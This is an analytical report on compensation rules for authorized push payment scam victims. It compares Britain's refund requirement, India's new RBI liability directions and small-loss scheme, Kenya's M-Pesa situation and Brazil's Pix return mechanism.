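Consumer losses to APP scams involving foreign accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and cases rose from 3,200 to 11,900. Losses had been fairly flat from 2020 to 2023. Criminals gain nothing directly from using payments that carry no refund, but British firms were closing more mule accounts, which would make foreign accounts more attractive. The timing is consistent with the requirement pushing scams toward foreign accounts, and most of the people interviewed believed this was happening. However, their views don't measure how much of the £39 million increase would have happened anyway.

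The evidence of displacement is weaker for crypto. Estimated losses on payments to exchanges rose from £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. They were already growing before the regulator published the final rule, grew faster during 2024, and fell slightly once the rule was in force. Frontier Economics extrapolated these estimates from 13 firms with a little over half the market, and left one company with unusually high losses out of the extrapolation. Wider use of crypto could account for much of the growth.

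Most firms already count crypto payments in their APP totals, so the £73 million fall already accounts for much of this increase. Subtracting the full £94 million rise would count much of it twice. But some firms exclude these payments, so the fall in scams across all payment types was probably somewhat smaller than £73 million.

Scams between customers of the same bank also increased, from under 2,000 cases in 2023 to nearly 18,000 in 2025, although losses rose much less. Total losses from unauthorized fraud barely changed, from £709 million in 2023 to £703 million in 2025. Card fraud losses rose by £44 million, but losses from break-ins to online and mobile accounts fell by a similar amount. Criminals therefore do not appear to have switched on any large scale from deceiving customers to stealing their passwords.

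### Costs to firms, especially small ones

The total that firms paid in refunds hardly changed, because a higher refund rate applied to smaller losses. Prevention, claims handling and reporting cost them an extra £44–56 million a year, with prevention making up about three-quarters. Frontier Economics scaled this estimate up from 17 firms that account for 75% of Faster Payments. When a firm could not say how much of a cost was due to the policies, Frontier assumed 50% for the low estimate and 80% for the high one, so the range partly reflects that assumption.

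Some of the administrative cost seems avoidable. Large banks manage claims with one another through a UK Finance system but need a separate Pay.UK system to deal with many other firms. Some small firms handle claims by email. Firms also reported spending staff time chasing others for their half of a refund.

Most firms' annual refund costs fell, or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue. Three firms had increases of more than 1%, including one of 2.6%. Frontier Economics calculates that losing 2.6% of revenue would reduce a typical bank's return on equity from 12.5% to 11.7%, assuming that costs take up 60% of its income. A young payment company may have much thinner margins. If costs took up 95% of its income, the same loss would remove about half its profit.

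The Payment Systems Regulator says there is no evidence that firms left the market because of the rule, but Tred, a small British financial technology company, withdrew in early 2025 and named the rule as a main reason. Tred's explanation is weak evidence of a wider problem, because a failing company may prefer to blame regulation and the number of payment firms becoming insolvent stayed stable. Small firms were more likely than larger ones to report moving staff and money away from fighting other kinds of fraud. Stricter account checks may exclude some honest customers, but firms supplied no comparable figures on payments wrongly delayed or accounts wrongly closed.

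### Whether the benefits exceed the costs

Frontier Economics compares the fall in fraud with the extra costs to firms. It leaves out refunds, which are transfers.

| Item | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in measured losses | +73 |
| Extra costs to firms | −44 to −56 |
| **Balance on measured items** | **+17 to +29** |
| Assumed fall in scams that victims have not yet reported | +18 |
| Growth in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
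| **Balance after both adjustments** | **−4 to +8** |

The £18 million estimate is based on the assumption that late-reported scams fell by the same proportion as the others. Frontier Economics considers this plausible because late-reported scams are larger, so firms gain more by stopping them. But many investment scams are discovered after the 13-month deadline for claims, and others pass through crypto exchanges. Firms may therefore have less reason to prevent these scams than the size of the losses suggests.

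The £39 million is the other extreme because it assumes the rule caused all the growth in international scams, which is unlikely. Excluding the uncertain £18 million, the policy's benefits equal its costs if the rule caused 44% to 74% of that growth, depending on which cost estimate is right.

The result depends even more on what losses would have been without the rule. The £73 million benefit assumes that they would have stayed at their 2023 level, and each percentage point of difference changes it by about £3.5 million. If AI and the growth of online payments would have raised losses by 10%, the benefit would be about £108 million. If name checks and longer payment holds would have reduced losses by 5% to 8% anyway, the balance on measured items would fall to about zero. Frontier Economics thinks growth was more likely and calls its estimate conservative. That is reasonable given the rise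 in scams the rule does not cover, but some of that rise may come from scammers moving away from payments it does cover, which would make the rise a poor guide to how fast fraud was growing.

Customers gained most from the change, while firms bore the extra costs. Frontier Economics credits customers with the whole £73 million: £34 million from scams that did not happen and £39 million from higher refunds. These amounts overlap slightly because the refund figure applies the higher refund rate to 2023's losses, some of which no longer occur. Applying that rate to the lower losses puts customers' gain at about £64 million and saves firms about £9 million in refunds. The total is the same either way, and it excludes the distress people avoid when a scam fails. In the regulator's survey, 85% of victims reported lasting effects such as anxiety or trusting other people less.

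## Limited compensation in India and discretionary refunds in Kenya

Victims of APP scams in India and Kenya bear most of the loss. From 1 January 2027, India will compensate some victims who lost up to ₹50,000 (roughly £400), mostly with the central bank's money. Kenya's central bank plans to issue compensation guidelines by the end of 2026. Until they take effect, a deceived M-Pesa customer's refund depends largely on how much money is left in the recipient's account and on what Safaricom decides.

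### India's old and new liability rules

The Reserve Bank of India's (RBI) *Customer Protection* (2017) entitles victims of unauthorized fraud to a full refund if the bank was at fault, or if the fault lay elsewhere in the payment system and they reported the fraud within three working days. Customers who were negligent, for instance by sharing a password, bear any losses that occur before they report the fraud. The bank must prove that the customer is liable, according to BloombergQuint's *RBI Revises Guidelines To Protect Victims Of Digital Fraud* (2017). Victims who sent the money themselves have no claim under this rule, because they authorized the payment.

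On 24 June 2026, the RBI (2026) issued replacement directions for seven types of bank, ranging from commercial banks to rural co-operatives, that apply to payments made from 1 January 2027. The main change is a new category, the "fraudulent electronic banking transaction", which covers more than unauthorized payments. The RBI's *Third Amendment Directions* (2026) for local area banks, which are small regional lenders, extend the definition to payments that a criminal makes with credentials obtained by fraud and payments that the customer approves "under coercion or duress". *RBI Revises Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Transactions*, by the law firm Fox Mandal, describes the same definition for commercial banks.

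The RBI's *Draft Reserve Bank of India (Commercial Banks – Responsible Business Conduct) Third Amendment Directions* (2026), from March, would also have covered a customer "tricked into willingly sending money to a scammer" who posed as a legitimate recipient. The final text leaves out this provision, which is close to the definition of an APP scam. The table shows what the remaining wording means for common scams.

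| What happens | Does the new definition cover it? |
|---|---|
| A caller talks the customer into revealing a one-time password and makes the payment | Yes, but revealing the password counts as negligence |
| A fake police officer threatens to arrest the customer unless they pay | Yes, as coercion |
| A fake bank employee persuades the customer to move savings to a "safe account" | Probably not, unless the caller also makes threats |
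| A fake seller, investment fund or romantic partner asks for money | No |

In Britain, purchase scams make up 71% of APP cases. If India's mix of scams is even roughly similar, the RBI excluded most APP victims from the rule when it dropped the clause on trickery.

*ELP IBC Update* (2026), from another Indian law firm, Economic Laws Practice, interprets the directions more broadly. It treats them as covering customers whom criminals manipulate into approving payments, including through impersonation. This reading is hard to reconcile with the wording, because coercion implies a threat and the RBI had a clause about deception available when it wrote the final version.

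Deceived customers may have a better argument under the definition of an unauthorized transaction, which includes any transaction "occurring on account of negligence by a bank". The victim of a fake investment fund could argue that her payment went through only because the bank lacked a fraud check that the RBI requires. No court can have ruled on this argument, because the directions are not yet in force.

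### Who was negligent, and who decides

If a payment falls within the definition, the refund depends on who was at fault. The bank must reverse the payment in full if its own negligence caused the fraud, whether or not the customer reported it. It must also do so if a third party, such as a telecom company, was at fault and the customer reported the fraud within five calendar days. If the customer's negligence caused the fraud, the customer bears the loss until they report it, apart from any compensation for small losses. The bank bears the loss from unauthorized payments made after the report.

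The RBI lists five examples of customer negligence:

- careless use of credentials, including giving them to someone else "whether intentionally or otherwise"
- failing to tell the bank promptly about a fraud or a lost card
- paying no attention to a specific, clear warning that a payment is probably a scam
- downloading a malicious app
- failing to give the bank a new phone number or email address

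India's definition of negligence is much stricter on customers than Britain's gross negligence standard. An Indian customer who reads out a one-time password to a convincing caller is negligent by definition. The new category therefore gives many victims of stolen credentials little beyond access to the small-loss scheme. The list of negligent acts is also open-ended, so a bank can argue that other behavior was negligent.

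The bank still has to prove its case under the 2017 rule, and Indian courts have held banks to that burden. In April 2026, the Bombay High Court ordered HDFC Bank to repay about ₹3.8 million to a customer after criminals took over his phone number. According to Economic Laws Practice, the court held that a bank cannot refuse a refund merely by showing that its system generated a one-time password. In 2025, the Rajasthan High Court upheld a similar refund of about ₹3.9 million by IDBI Bank. Both cases concerned payments the customer did not make, so they offer little help to someone who was tricked into making the payment.

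However, few customers will go to court over a small loss, and the bank decides how to classify each complaint. If a customer loses ₹20,000 and the bank finds that its own systems were at fault, it must restore the full amount. If it finds that the customer was negligent, the customer receives ₹17,000 in compensation, of which the bank pays only ₹2,000. Banks will therefore be tempted to blame the customer in doubtful cases, and most customers will have little reason to object, since a successful dispute would gain them only another ₹3,000. The RBI requires banks to give reasons when they reject a complaint, but this is a weak safeguard when customers have so little to gain from a challenge.

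The directions do not specify who bears the loss when a customer who was not negligent is coerced into making a payment and the bank has followed every rule. Economic Laws Practice interprets them as making customers liable only when they were negligent, which would entitle this customer to a full refund. The burden of proof supports that interpretation, but a bank could reply that no paragraph requires it to pay. The small-loss scheme covers only losses caused by the customer's negligence, so if the bank's argument succeeded, a careful victim would be worse off than a negligent one.

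Some customers may also wait longer for their money. BloombergQuint reported that the 2017 rule gave banks ten working days to reverse a fraudulent payment they were liable for and 90 days to settle a complaint. The new limit for complaints is 45 days for domestic fraud and 60 days for cross-border fraud. But the requirement to give a provisional credit, which the customer cannot spend, now applies only to credit cards, so someone whose bank account is empty could wait more than six weeks.

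The directions do not bind UPI apps such as PhonePe and Google Pay, and mention them only as a possible source of a "third-party breach". If a flaw in an app leads to an unauthorized payment, the customer's bank has to reverse it and then try to recover the money from the app company under any contract between them. The app company could add a warning to its payment screen, but the directions give it no direct financial reason to do so.

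### The small-loss scheme

Customers whose negligence led to a loss of up to ₹50,000 can receive 85% of the net loss or ₹25,000, whichever is lower. The net loss is the loss minus any money the bank recovers. The scheme is open to individuals and sole proprietors, who must report the fraud within five calendar days to both their bank and the national cybercrime portal or helpline. Each person can receive compensation only once in their lifetime, a limit that was also in the draft.

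The final version also keeps the draft's cost split for domestic fraud. The RBI pays 65% of the loss, and the customer's bank and the bank that first received the money pay 10% each. When the money goes abroad, the customer's bank pays both banks' shares.

| Loss | Victim receives | Victim bears | RBI pays | Each bank pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ₹5,000 | ₹4,250 | ₹750 | ₹3,250 | ₹500 |
| ₹20,000 | ₹17,000 | ₹3,000 | ₹13,000 | ₹2,000 |
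| ₹29,412 | ₹25,000 | ₹4,412 | ₹19,118 | ₹2,941 |
| ₹50,000 | ₹25,000 | ₹25,000 | ₹19,118 | ₹2,941 |
| ₹50,001 | ₹0 | ₹50,001 | ₹0 | ₹0 |

Compensation reaches its maximum when the loss is ₹29,412, because 85% of that sum is ₹25,000. It stays there until the loss reaches ₹50,000 and then drops to zero, so losing one more rupee can leave the victim ₹25,001 worse off. The ₹50,000 limit applies to the gross loss. Someone who loses ₹60,000 and recovers ₹20,000 is therefore ineligible, although their net loss is ₹40,000.

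The victim receives the same total whether the bank recovers money before or after paying compensation. If a customer loses ₹40,000 and the bank recovers ₹15,000 before paying compensation, the customer receives that ₹15,000 plus 85% of the remaining ₹25,000, or ₹36,250 in total. If the bank has already paid ₹25,000 when it recovers the ₹15,000, the customer gets ₹11,250 of the recovered money, for the same total. Under Britain's rule, by contrast, money recovered after a refund goes first to the firms, even if the victim has not been fully repaid.

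The lifetime limit could discourage people from reporting very small losses, because a customer who claims ₹850 for a ₹1,000 loss gives up the chance of a later payment of up to ₹25,000. Waiting makes financial sense if the customer thinks there is more than a 3.4% chance of a ₹25,000 claim before the scheme ends. Few people should think the risk is that high unless they expect the RBI to extend the scheme, which covers only fraud in its first year. The limit does more harm to people whom criminals target repeatedly, and repeat targeting may become more common if AI makes small scams cheap to run.

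Nearly 65% of digital frauds in India involve less than ₹50,000, according to a figure from the RBI's governor reported by TaxGuru, an Indian tax and law website. These frauds account for a much smaller share of the money. Indians reported 2.8 million cases of payment fraud in 2025, worth ₹229 billion in total, or roughly ₹82,000 per case. If 65% of the cases involved less than ₹50,000, those smaller cases totaled at most ₹91 billion, so at least 60% of the money was lost in cases above the scheme's limit. The scheme also excludes many of the smaller cases, because the victim was tricked rather than coerced.

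### How much the banks' shares encourage prevention

A bank that pays 10% of a loss has one-tenth as much financial incentive to prevent it as a bank that pays the whole loss. If a ₹20,000 payment has a 2% risk of being a covered fraud, a check that halves the risk would prevent an expected loss of ₹200 and be worth buying at any price below that. However, each bank would save only ₹20. If the two banks split a full refund, as British firms do, each would save ₹100.

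The incentive also weakens as the loss grows. Each bank's share of a ₹50,000 loss is 5.9%. For larger losses, a bank pays nothing if it can show that the customer was negligent. Banks also pay nothing when a victim has already used their one claim. The rule therefore gives banks the least reason to act when customers have the most to lose or have already proved vulnerable, which is often when a check would be most useful.

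Banks have a stronger incentive to install the systems the RBI requires, because failing to do so counts as negligence and can make them liable for the whole loss. The rule should therefore work well for required checks, but a bank that thinks of a new check would gain only its small share of the savings. Any other negligence rule has much the same weakness.

The cost split also affects how carefully banks examine claims. The customer's bank decides whether a loss is genuine but pays only about 12% of the compensation for a domestic fraud. Two friends could stage a theft of ₹29,412 and collect ₹25,000, and the bank that approved the claim would lose ₹2,941. If a proper investigation costs ₹4,000, paying the claim is cheaper for the bank. The friends would have to file a false report with the police portal, and each could do this only once as a victim, which should deter most people. But organized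 groups could recruit many account holders, much as they recruit mules. The directions require internal audits of the banks' claims, and customers must repay any compensation they received for a false claim.

When it published the draft in March, the RBI (2026) said it would review the scheme after a year, aiming to raise the banks' share of compensation and reduce or end its own. If the two banks split the whole 85% equally, the check in the example would save each of them ₹85, almost as much as under Britain's split. The first year may be useful mainly for finding out how many people claim. Banks have to send their claims to an address at the Depositor Education and Awareness Fund, which holds money from dormant accounts, so the RBI's share probably comes from there.

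In the meantime, a central bank subsidy has some advantages for small banks. The same rule applies to national banks and rural co-operatives, and a co-operative may have little capital and no fraud specialists. Paying 10% of losses up to ₹29,412 will not bankrupt it. If the rule had begun with full refunds, small banks might have restricted digital payments before anyone knew what the refunds would cost.

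### "Digital arrest" and the Supreme Court

The coercion clause fits "digital arrest" particularly well. In this crime, criminals pose as police officers or judges on a video call, accuse the victim of a crime and order them to stay on camera until they have paid. India's cybercrime portal received 21,928 such complaints in the first eight months of 2026, involving more than ₹6.47 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court seeks bank liability for digital arrest fraud losses* (2026). That averages about ₹295,000 per complaint, almost six times the limit of the small-loss scheme. Most of the money was therefore probably lost in cases above the limit, where victims bear the entire loss unless they can show that the bank is liable.

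India's Supreme Court has pressed the RBI to go further. *Supreme Court to vet RBI's digital fraud regulations before notification* (Roy, 2026) reports that the court took up the issue on its own initiative after an elderly couple lost ₹10.5 million to impersonators who used forged court orders. On 29 October 2026, it ordered that the RBI's planned regulations must require financial institutions to compensate victims when a fraud results from a failure of due diligence. The compensation must be "not less than the amount lost by the customer", according to the order's text in The Hitavada's *Banks must compensate digital fraudvictims if due diligencefails* (2026). The order covers both digital arrest and "cyber fraud", so it could protect deceived customers whom the June directions exclude.

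This would still be a negligence rule, and its effect would depend on what counts as due diligence. Chief Justice Surya Kant asked why an unusually large transfer from a pensioner's savings should not lead the bank to intervene, and the court wanted banks to suspend unusual payments and verify them in person. These checks are expensive, but they can prevent large losses. If a ₹295,000 payment has a 2% chance of being a scam, a check that halves the risk prevents an expected loss of ₹2,950, which would pay for a long phone call and perhaps a home visit.

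Another judge, Joymalya Bagchi, asked why banks should not be strictly liable when they fail to provide safeguards. Strict liability would apply even without such a failure, whereas the court's order still requires someone to investigate each case and find that the bank failed. Only the bank can see what its software detected and why nobody acted on it, so the rule would be much more useful to victims if banks had to disclose those records or prove they had been diligent.

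The RBI's lawyer told the court that complaints had fallen by about half. Banks had no general duty to refund these victims, so such a duty cannot explain the fall. It could reflect public warnings, police action or intervention by bank staff, which he also mentioned. The RBI aimed to issue the regulations by 30 November and bring them into force by the end of the year. It also published draft controls on payments in November. According to Roy's *Digital arrest scams*, however, the court was still asking the RBI on 30 November to consider strengthening the proposed liability rules. For now, the small-loss scheme is the only part of India's response that promises a coerced customer a definite sum, and it does so only if the customer was negligent and lost no more than ₹50,000.

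### What M-Pesa customers can recover

Kenya has no equivalent of Britain's refund duty or India's small-loss scheme. Kinyanjui reports in *CBK sets timeline for digital fraud compensation rules* that the Central Bank of Kenya acknowledges that users lack a clear system for seeking redress. A deceived customer can ask Safaricom to reverse the payment, report the crime to the police or sue the person who received the money. Suing is rarely worthwhile for a small sum, and the receiving account may be registered to someone who knows nothing about the scam.

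Reversals mainly remedy mistakes. A customer who sends money to the wrong number can forward the confirmation message to Safaricom and ask for the payment back, and Safaricom can return whatever is still in the recipient's account. This works fairly well when the recipient is an honest stranger who has not noticed the extra money. But a scammer is waiting for the payment and can withdraw it from an agent within minutes, so a victim who takes an hour to realize what happened will often be too late.

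A reversal also differs from a refund because the money comes out of the recipient's balance, so Safaricom loses nothing whether or not the reversal succeeds. Paying the victim from Safaricom's own funds would be a matter of goodwill.

Automatic reversals would create a new kind of fraud. A customer could pay a shopkeeper KSh 3,000, leave with the goods and then report the payment as a mistake. Safaricom therefore needs to hear from the recipient before it returns the money, at least when the two parties disagree. It could freeze the disputed sum in the meantime, which would protect a real victim but make an honest shopkeeper wait. A shorter freeze would do less harm to honest recipients, but a victim needs enough time to notice the scam.

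### One company on both sides of the payment

Most M-Pesa scams take place entirely within Safaricom's system, so the company can see the victim's and the mule's accounts, earlier complaints about the mule and the attempt to withdraw cash. In Britain, two competing firms usually each hold part of this information.

A liability rule would also be simpler and stronger because Safaricom serves both the sender and the recipient, so it would have nobody to share the loss with. If it had to refund victims in full, it would gain from any check that cost less than the fraud it prevented. It could also compare warning the sender with freezing the recipient's account and choose the cheaper one, so a regulator wouldn't have to guess which that was.

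Safaricom charges fees on many transfers and cash withdrawals, so when it isn't liable for the loss, a scam payment can bring it a little income. It does have reasons to fight fraud, since people who fear losing their money may keep less of it in M-Pesa. But a dissatisfied customer whose family and employer all use M-Pesa cannot easily leave, so reputation is a weaker incentive for Safaricom than for banks in a market with many competitors.

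Safaricom also judges complaints about its own conduct and holds nearly all the evidence. In Britain, the victim's bank has a reason to find fault with the mule's bank, because the mule's bank pays half of the refund. No other payment firm has an interest in showing that Safaricom should have closed a mule account sooner. An independent body that could demand the account records would therefore matter more in Kenya than in a country where banks check up on one another.

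Britain's rule would not cover most M-Pesa scams if Kenya copied it unchanged, because it excludes transfers between two customers of the same firm.

### Kenya's planned rules

The Central Bank of Kenya plans to write its compensation guidelines with other financial regulators and the Competition Authority, according to Kinyanjui. The guidelines, part of the country's financial inclusion strategy for 2025–2028, are meant to create a structured system for compensating people who lose money to scams on digital financial services. The announced plan does not settle who would pay, how much victims would get or how careful they would have to be. The guidelines will give Safaricom a reason to detect mules if it has to pay, but if the money comes from a public fund, as most of it does in India, they will help victims and do little to prevent scams.

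Regulators have poor data for these choices. In a 2021 survey for the Competition Authority, 82% of respondents had received suspicious calls or messages that asked for money or personal details or offered fraudulent services. The survey did not measure how much people lost, and without that figure nobody can estimate the cost of refunds or set a sensible cap.

A second measure, the draft Financial Consumer Protection Framework, would apply one standard to banks, telecom companies, savings co-operatives and other providers. Several regulators now divide responsibility for them. Mburugu (2026), in *The Financial Consumer Protection Framework*, writes that providers would have to monitor fraud risks, alert customers and support them "when things go wrong". They would also have to help reverse mistaken payments and, in a dispute, prove that they had carried out the transaction correctly.

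These duties would help victims of mistakes and unauthorized fraud more than victims of APP scams. When a customer enters the right PIN and the number the scammer gave them, the provider has carried out the transaction correctly. It can prove this from its records and owe the customer nothing. "Support" might mean a refund or just a helpline. A rule that protected deceived senders would have to require evidence from the provider on whether it should have recognized the recipient as a likely mule. The framework was still a draft in April 2026, and companies could still press for changes.

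### Limited refunds when users are poor

One argument for limited refunds is that a provider may make only a few cents from a small transfer, so a single large refund could exceed what it earns from thousands of customers. The provider might respond by raising fees, limiting payments or rejecting people it considers risky. In countries where mobile money gave many people their first account, people who lose access could have to go back to carrying cash, which thieves can also steal.

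The average cost of refunds in India would be modest. UPI carried more than 192 billion payments in 2025. Even if all ₹229 billion of reported digital payment fraud had gone through UPI, refunding it in full would have cost at most about ₹1.20 per payment, excluding administrative costs and claims from people who do not currently report fraud. A flat charge of that size would be trivial on a ₹5,000 transfer but would add 6% to the price of a ₹20 snack. A charge proportional to the payment, or one only on larger transfers to new recipients, would spare the smallest purchases most or all of that cost.

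A flat charge would be unfair in another way if refunds had no upper limit, because wealthier people can lose much more in a scam. A street vendor's fee would help to replace a retired executive's ₹10 million. This is a good reason to cap refunds, especially in a country where incomes vary widely.

The counterargument is that poor users are least able to bear a loss, so insurance is worth more to them. Economists often assume that an extra rupee is worth half as much to someone with twice the wealth. Suppose two people each face a one-in-1,000 chance of losing ₹20,000, an expected loss of ₹20. Under that assumption, someone whose entire savings are ₹30,000 would pay up to about ₹33 for full protection, while someone with ₹3 million would pay barely more than ₹20. If the cost of running a refund scheme raised the price of protection from ₹20 to ₹26, it would still be worth buying for the poorer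 person but not for the richer one.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem. Thin margins and unequal incomes are reasons to limit the largest refunds, while the needs of poor users are a reason to refund small losses almost completely. India's scheme does roughly this for losses below ₹29,412. Its lifetime limit is harder to defend on these grounds, because a second loss hurts at least as much as the first. So is its exclusion of tricked customers, because a family loses its savings whether the scammer used threats or tricks.

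The drop to zero above ₹50,000 is also hard to justify. A wealthy customer who loses ₹40,000 receives ₹25,000, while a poor family that loses its entire savings of ₹60,000 receives nothing. The RBI could instead pay up to ₹25,000 toward a loss of any size. If about 35% of the 2.8 million frauds reported in 2025 were above the limit and every one of those victims qualified, the change would add about ₹24.5 billion a year in compensation, or 11% of reported losses. The real cost would be lower because many of those cases would fail the scheme's other conditions.

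## Freezing and returning the money in Brazil's Pix

Since 2021, a Brazilian procedure called the Mecanismo Especial de Devolução (MED) has let payment firms freeze money in a suspected fraudster's account and return it to the victim without the account holder's consent. The MED returns only what is left in the accounts. If the criminal has emptied them, the victim gets nothing from the MED and, to recover the loss, has to show that a payment firm was at fault.

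### From the victim's report to the return

A victim has 80 days from the payment to make a claim through their bank's app or customer service. The MED applies even if a criminal tricked or threatened them into approving the payment with a password or fingerprint. It therefore covers the deceived customers whom India's new rules leave out. It does not cover payments sent to the wrong person by mistake, or disputes with a genuine seller over late or disappointing goods.

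The Banco Central do Brasil's *Guia de implementação dos procedimentos de devolução no Pix* sets out these steps and deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The sending firm registers the claim | 30 minutes from the complaint, in 95% of cases |
| Each receiving firm freezes the money | Immediately |
| Each receiving firm decides whether its customer committed fraud | 7 calendar days |
| The sending firm finishes its own review and requests the return | 72 hours |
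| Each receiving firm sends the money back | 6 hours, in 99% of cases |

The sending firm must register the claim before judging it, and must not ask for a police report first. Registering first makes sense because a firm can undo a mistaken freeze but usually can't recover money that has left the account. If the receiving account holds less than the claim, the receiving firm freezes the whole balance and then any new deposits until the frozen total equals the claim.

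Firms return the money one after another, so a claim involving four of them can take about 11 days. The wait does little harm once the money is frozen. The sending firm's 72-hour deadline is a bigger weakness, because if the firm misses it, the system closes the claim and the receiving firms have to release the frozen money. A victim can therefore lose money that another bank had already found.

### Why the first version recovered so little

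Until 2026, firms could freeze and return money only from the first account that received it, and criminals had usually already moved it on. In 2025, firms recovered an average of 9.3% of the value that victims contested, according to the Banco Central do Brasil's *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025). The monthly figures come from the central bank's *27ª Reunião Plenária* (2025), a presentation to the Pix industry forum.

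| Period in 2025 | Contested | Returned | Not returned because the account held too little | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–August (monthly average) | R$607m | R$56m | R$502m | 9.2% |
| September | R$712m | R$73m | R$550m | 10.2% |
| October | R$764m | R$70m | R$639m | 9.2% |
| November | R$881m | R$63m | R$696m | 7.1% |

Over these 11 months, firms returned about R$650 million of the R$7.2 billion contested. Another R$5.9 billion, or 82% of the contested value, was not returned because account balances were insufficient. The rest was not returned because accounts were closed or for other reasons.

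Victims as a group probably did even worse than these rates suggest. From January to August, firms rejected 72% of claims, but "other reasons" for not returning money make up only 7% of the value. The value figures therefore seem to leave out most claims that firms rejected as not fraudulent. British receiving firms returned 16% of the value of eligible claims in the refund rule's first year, but this rate is not directly comparable with Brazil's because the two countries count claims differently.

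Making it easier to report a scam did not solve the problem. Since 1 October 2025, Brazilian firms have had to offer a button in their apps that lets customers contest a payment without speaking to anyone. Claims rose from 1.3 million in September to 3.5 million in October, but the share that firms accepted fell from 24% to 12%, and then to 9% in November. Firms returned less money in November than in September. Many of the extra claims probably concerned mistakes or commercial disputes. Reporting a scam faster also does not help if the criminal empties the account within a minute.

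### Following the money through later accounts

The new version, MED 2.0, traces the money beyond the first account. When the sending firm registers a claim, the central bank's directory of Pix accounts maps the payments out of the first account, then the payments out of the accounts that received them. The search can be narrowed by the size and number of payments, the time between money entering and leaving an account, and the number of steps from the victim. An algorithm selects the most likely routes, and the directory sends a freeze request to every receiving firm along them.

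Since November 2025, firms have also had to give the central bank data on Pix payments between their own customers. Without those data, a criminal could break the trail by moving money between two accounts at the same bank.

In an example from the Banco Central do Brasil, a victim sends R$1,000 to a fraudster, who immediately spreads it across four mule accounts. The directory sends return requests in order of priority, starting with the first account.

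| Account | Frozen | Returned | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster's account | R$0 | R$0 | R$1,000 |
| Mule A | R$200 | R$200 | R$800 |
| Mule B | R$0 | R$0 | R$800 |
| Mule C | R$50 | R$50 | R$750 |
| Mule D | R$800 | R$750 | R$0 |

Money from three later accounts covers the whole loss, whereas the first version of the MED would have recovered nothing. The example is optimistic because it assumes that one mule still has R$800. Some of that money could also have come from another victim, and if both victims file claims, they may compete for the same balance.

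Firms can return money from an account only if fraud has been confirmed at every step from the victim to that account. Suppose money goes from the victim to account A, then to B and then to C. If B's bank decides that its customer did nothing wrong, the victim cannot recover the money in C through this route, even if C is a mule. This protects honest businesses, since B might be a shop and C its supplier. But it also means that one careless review can block recovery from accounts further along the chain.

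Tracing recovers more when more of the money stays in later accounts. Suppose each account on a route still holds 9% of what it received when the freeze arrives. Tracing through three accounts would then recover about 25% of the loss, nearly three times the old rate, and the criminal would keep the other 75%. Criminals can respond by withdrawing cash or buying cryptocurrency sooner, which takes the money out of Pix.

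The Banco Central do Brasil does not appear to have published a recovery rate for 2026. In March, it was still developing ways to measure how well the new version works, according to its *28ª Reunião Plenária* (2026).

The new version also started later than planned. In December 2025, the central bank planned to begin tracing money beyond the first account on 2 February 2026. Firms had to adopt the new system that day, but the central bank postponed the deeper tracing to 11 May, along with the end of a waiver for firms. In August, it still had to clarify that the tracing had been running since 11 May, as reported in Jornal de Brasília's *BC esclarece informação sobre Mecanismo Especial de Devolução 2 0* (2026). Any recovery rate for all of 2026 will therefore mix more than four months of the old method with less than eight of the new one.

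### The risk to innocent recipients

Firms freeze money before they investigate, so mistaken and dishonest claims harm innocent recipients. In November 2025, firms rejected almost 3 million claims. Some of the accounts involved will have held little money, but others must have belonged to honest people who lost access to their money for up to a week. A shopkeeper who needs the day's takings to buy stock for the next morning can be harmed even if the bank later releases all the money.

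Recipients cannot opt out of freezes and debits, because Pix firms must include the power to do both in their customer contracts and must end the contract of an existing customer who refuses. Firms can also freeze a suspicious payment for 72 hours without waiting for a complaint. Since September 2025, this power has covered business accounts as well as personal ones, according to the Banco Central do Brasil.

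The rules protect sellers who acted in good faith. If a criminal uses a victim's R$1,000 to buy a phone, the shop keeps the money. A Pix customer must prove that the seller committed the fraud, unlike a card customer seeking a chargeback. This protection is fair to the shop, but it lets criminals turn traceable money into goods they can resell.

Criminals have used the MED itself to steal. In the "wrong Pix" scam described by O Popular, a criminal sends someone money, say R$500, claims it was a mistake and asks for it back. The recipient sends R$500 in a new payment, and the criminal then reports the original payment as fraud. If the bank believes the report, it takes another R$500 from the recipient, who has now paid out R$1,000 after receiving R$500. The recipient would be safer using the return function in their app, which sends the money back to the original payer and links the return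 to the first payment.

*Nova regra do Pix* (Pickler, 2026) reports that recipients have had 80 days to contest a return of this kind since September 2026. The deadline applies to people who received a legitimate payment and lost it through a fraudulent claim, according to *Nova regra do Pix amplia prazo para contestar golpe* (iG, 2026). Like scam victims, they can recover only money that hasn't already been moved. The central bank also plans to introduce a separate tool for returning mistaken payments in 2027, according to *Pix terá nova ferramenta para devolução e travas contra golpes em 2027* (Yuge, 2026). That could reduce the number of people who report a mistake as a fraud.

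A recipient can lose more than the disputed sum if the decision is wrong. When a firm concludes that a customer committed fraud, it adds a fraud mark to the customer's record in the central bank's directory and must block their Pix payments at that firm, except for returns. An industry working group proposed a dedicated system for contesting these marks, but the Banco Central do Brasil rejected the idea. An innocent customer therefore has to persuade the firm that made the mark to cancel it.

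Firms also lack a common standard for deciding what counts as fraud. The central bank planned to set minimum criteria in 2026, but Shinohara (2026) reports in *BC planeja agenda de segurança do Pix com melhorias em bloqueio* that they were still on its agenda on 26 November, along with improvements to the 72-hour freeze. Until it sets them, two banks can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Such disagreements are more serious now that, with tracing, each claim can involve several banks and many more recipients.

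### When a firm must pay from its own funds

The Pix rules seldom require a firm to use its own money. Two examples of when they do, neither of which is an APP scam, involve duplicate payments and unauthorized recurring payments. If a sending firm accidentally makes a payment twice, the receiving firm takes the extra money back from the recipient's account. The receiving firm owes nothing if the account is empty, but it is responsible if it refused the request to return the money while the account still held funds. A sending firm must also use its own money if it makes a recurring payment through Pix Automático, the system's version of direct debit, that the customer had not authorized.

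The Pix regulations make a firm responsible for fraud losses that result from failures in its own risk management. A victim whose bank denies such a failure usually has to go to court.

Since 2012, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for most questions of federal law, has treated fraud by outsiders as part of the risk of running a bank. Its Súmula 479, a summary of settled case law, makes banks strictly liable for such fraud in banking operations. But under the Consumer Defense Code, a bank can escape liability by proving that its service was not defective, or that the customer or a third party was solely to blame. Many cases therefore depend on whether the bank missed something it should have noticed, so the rule works much like a negligence standard.

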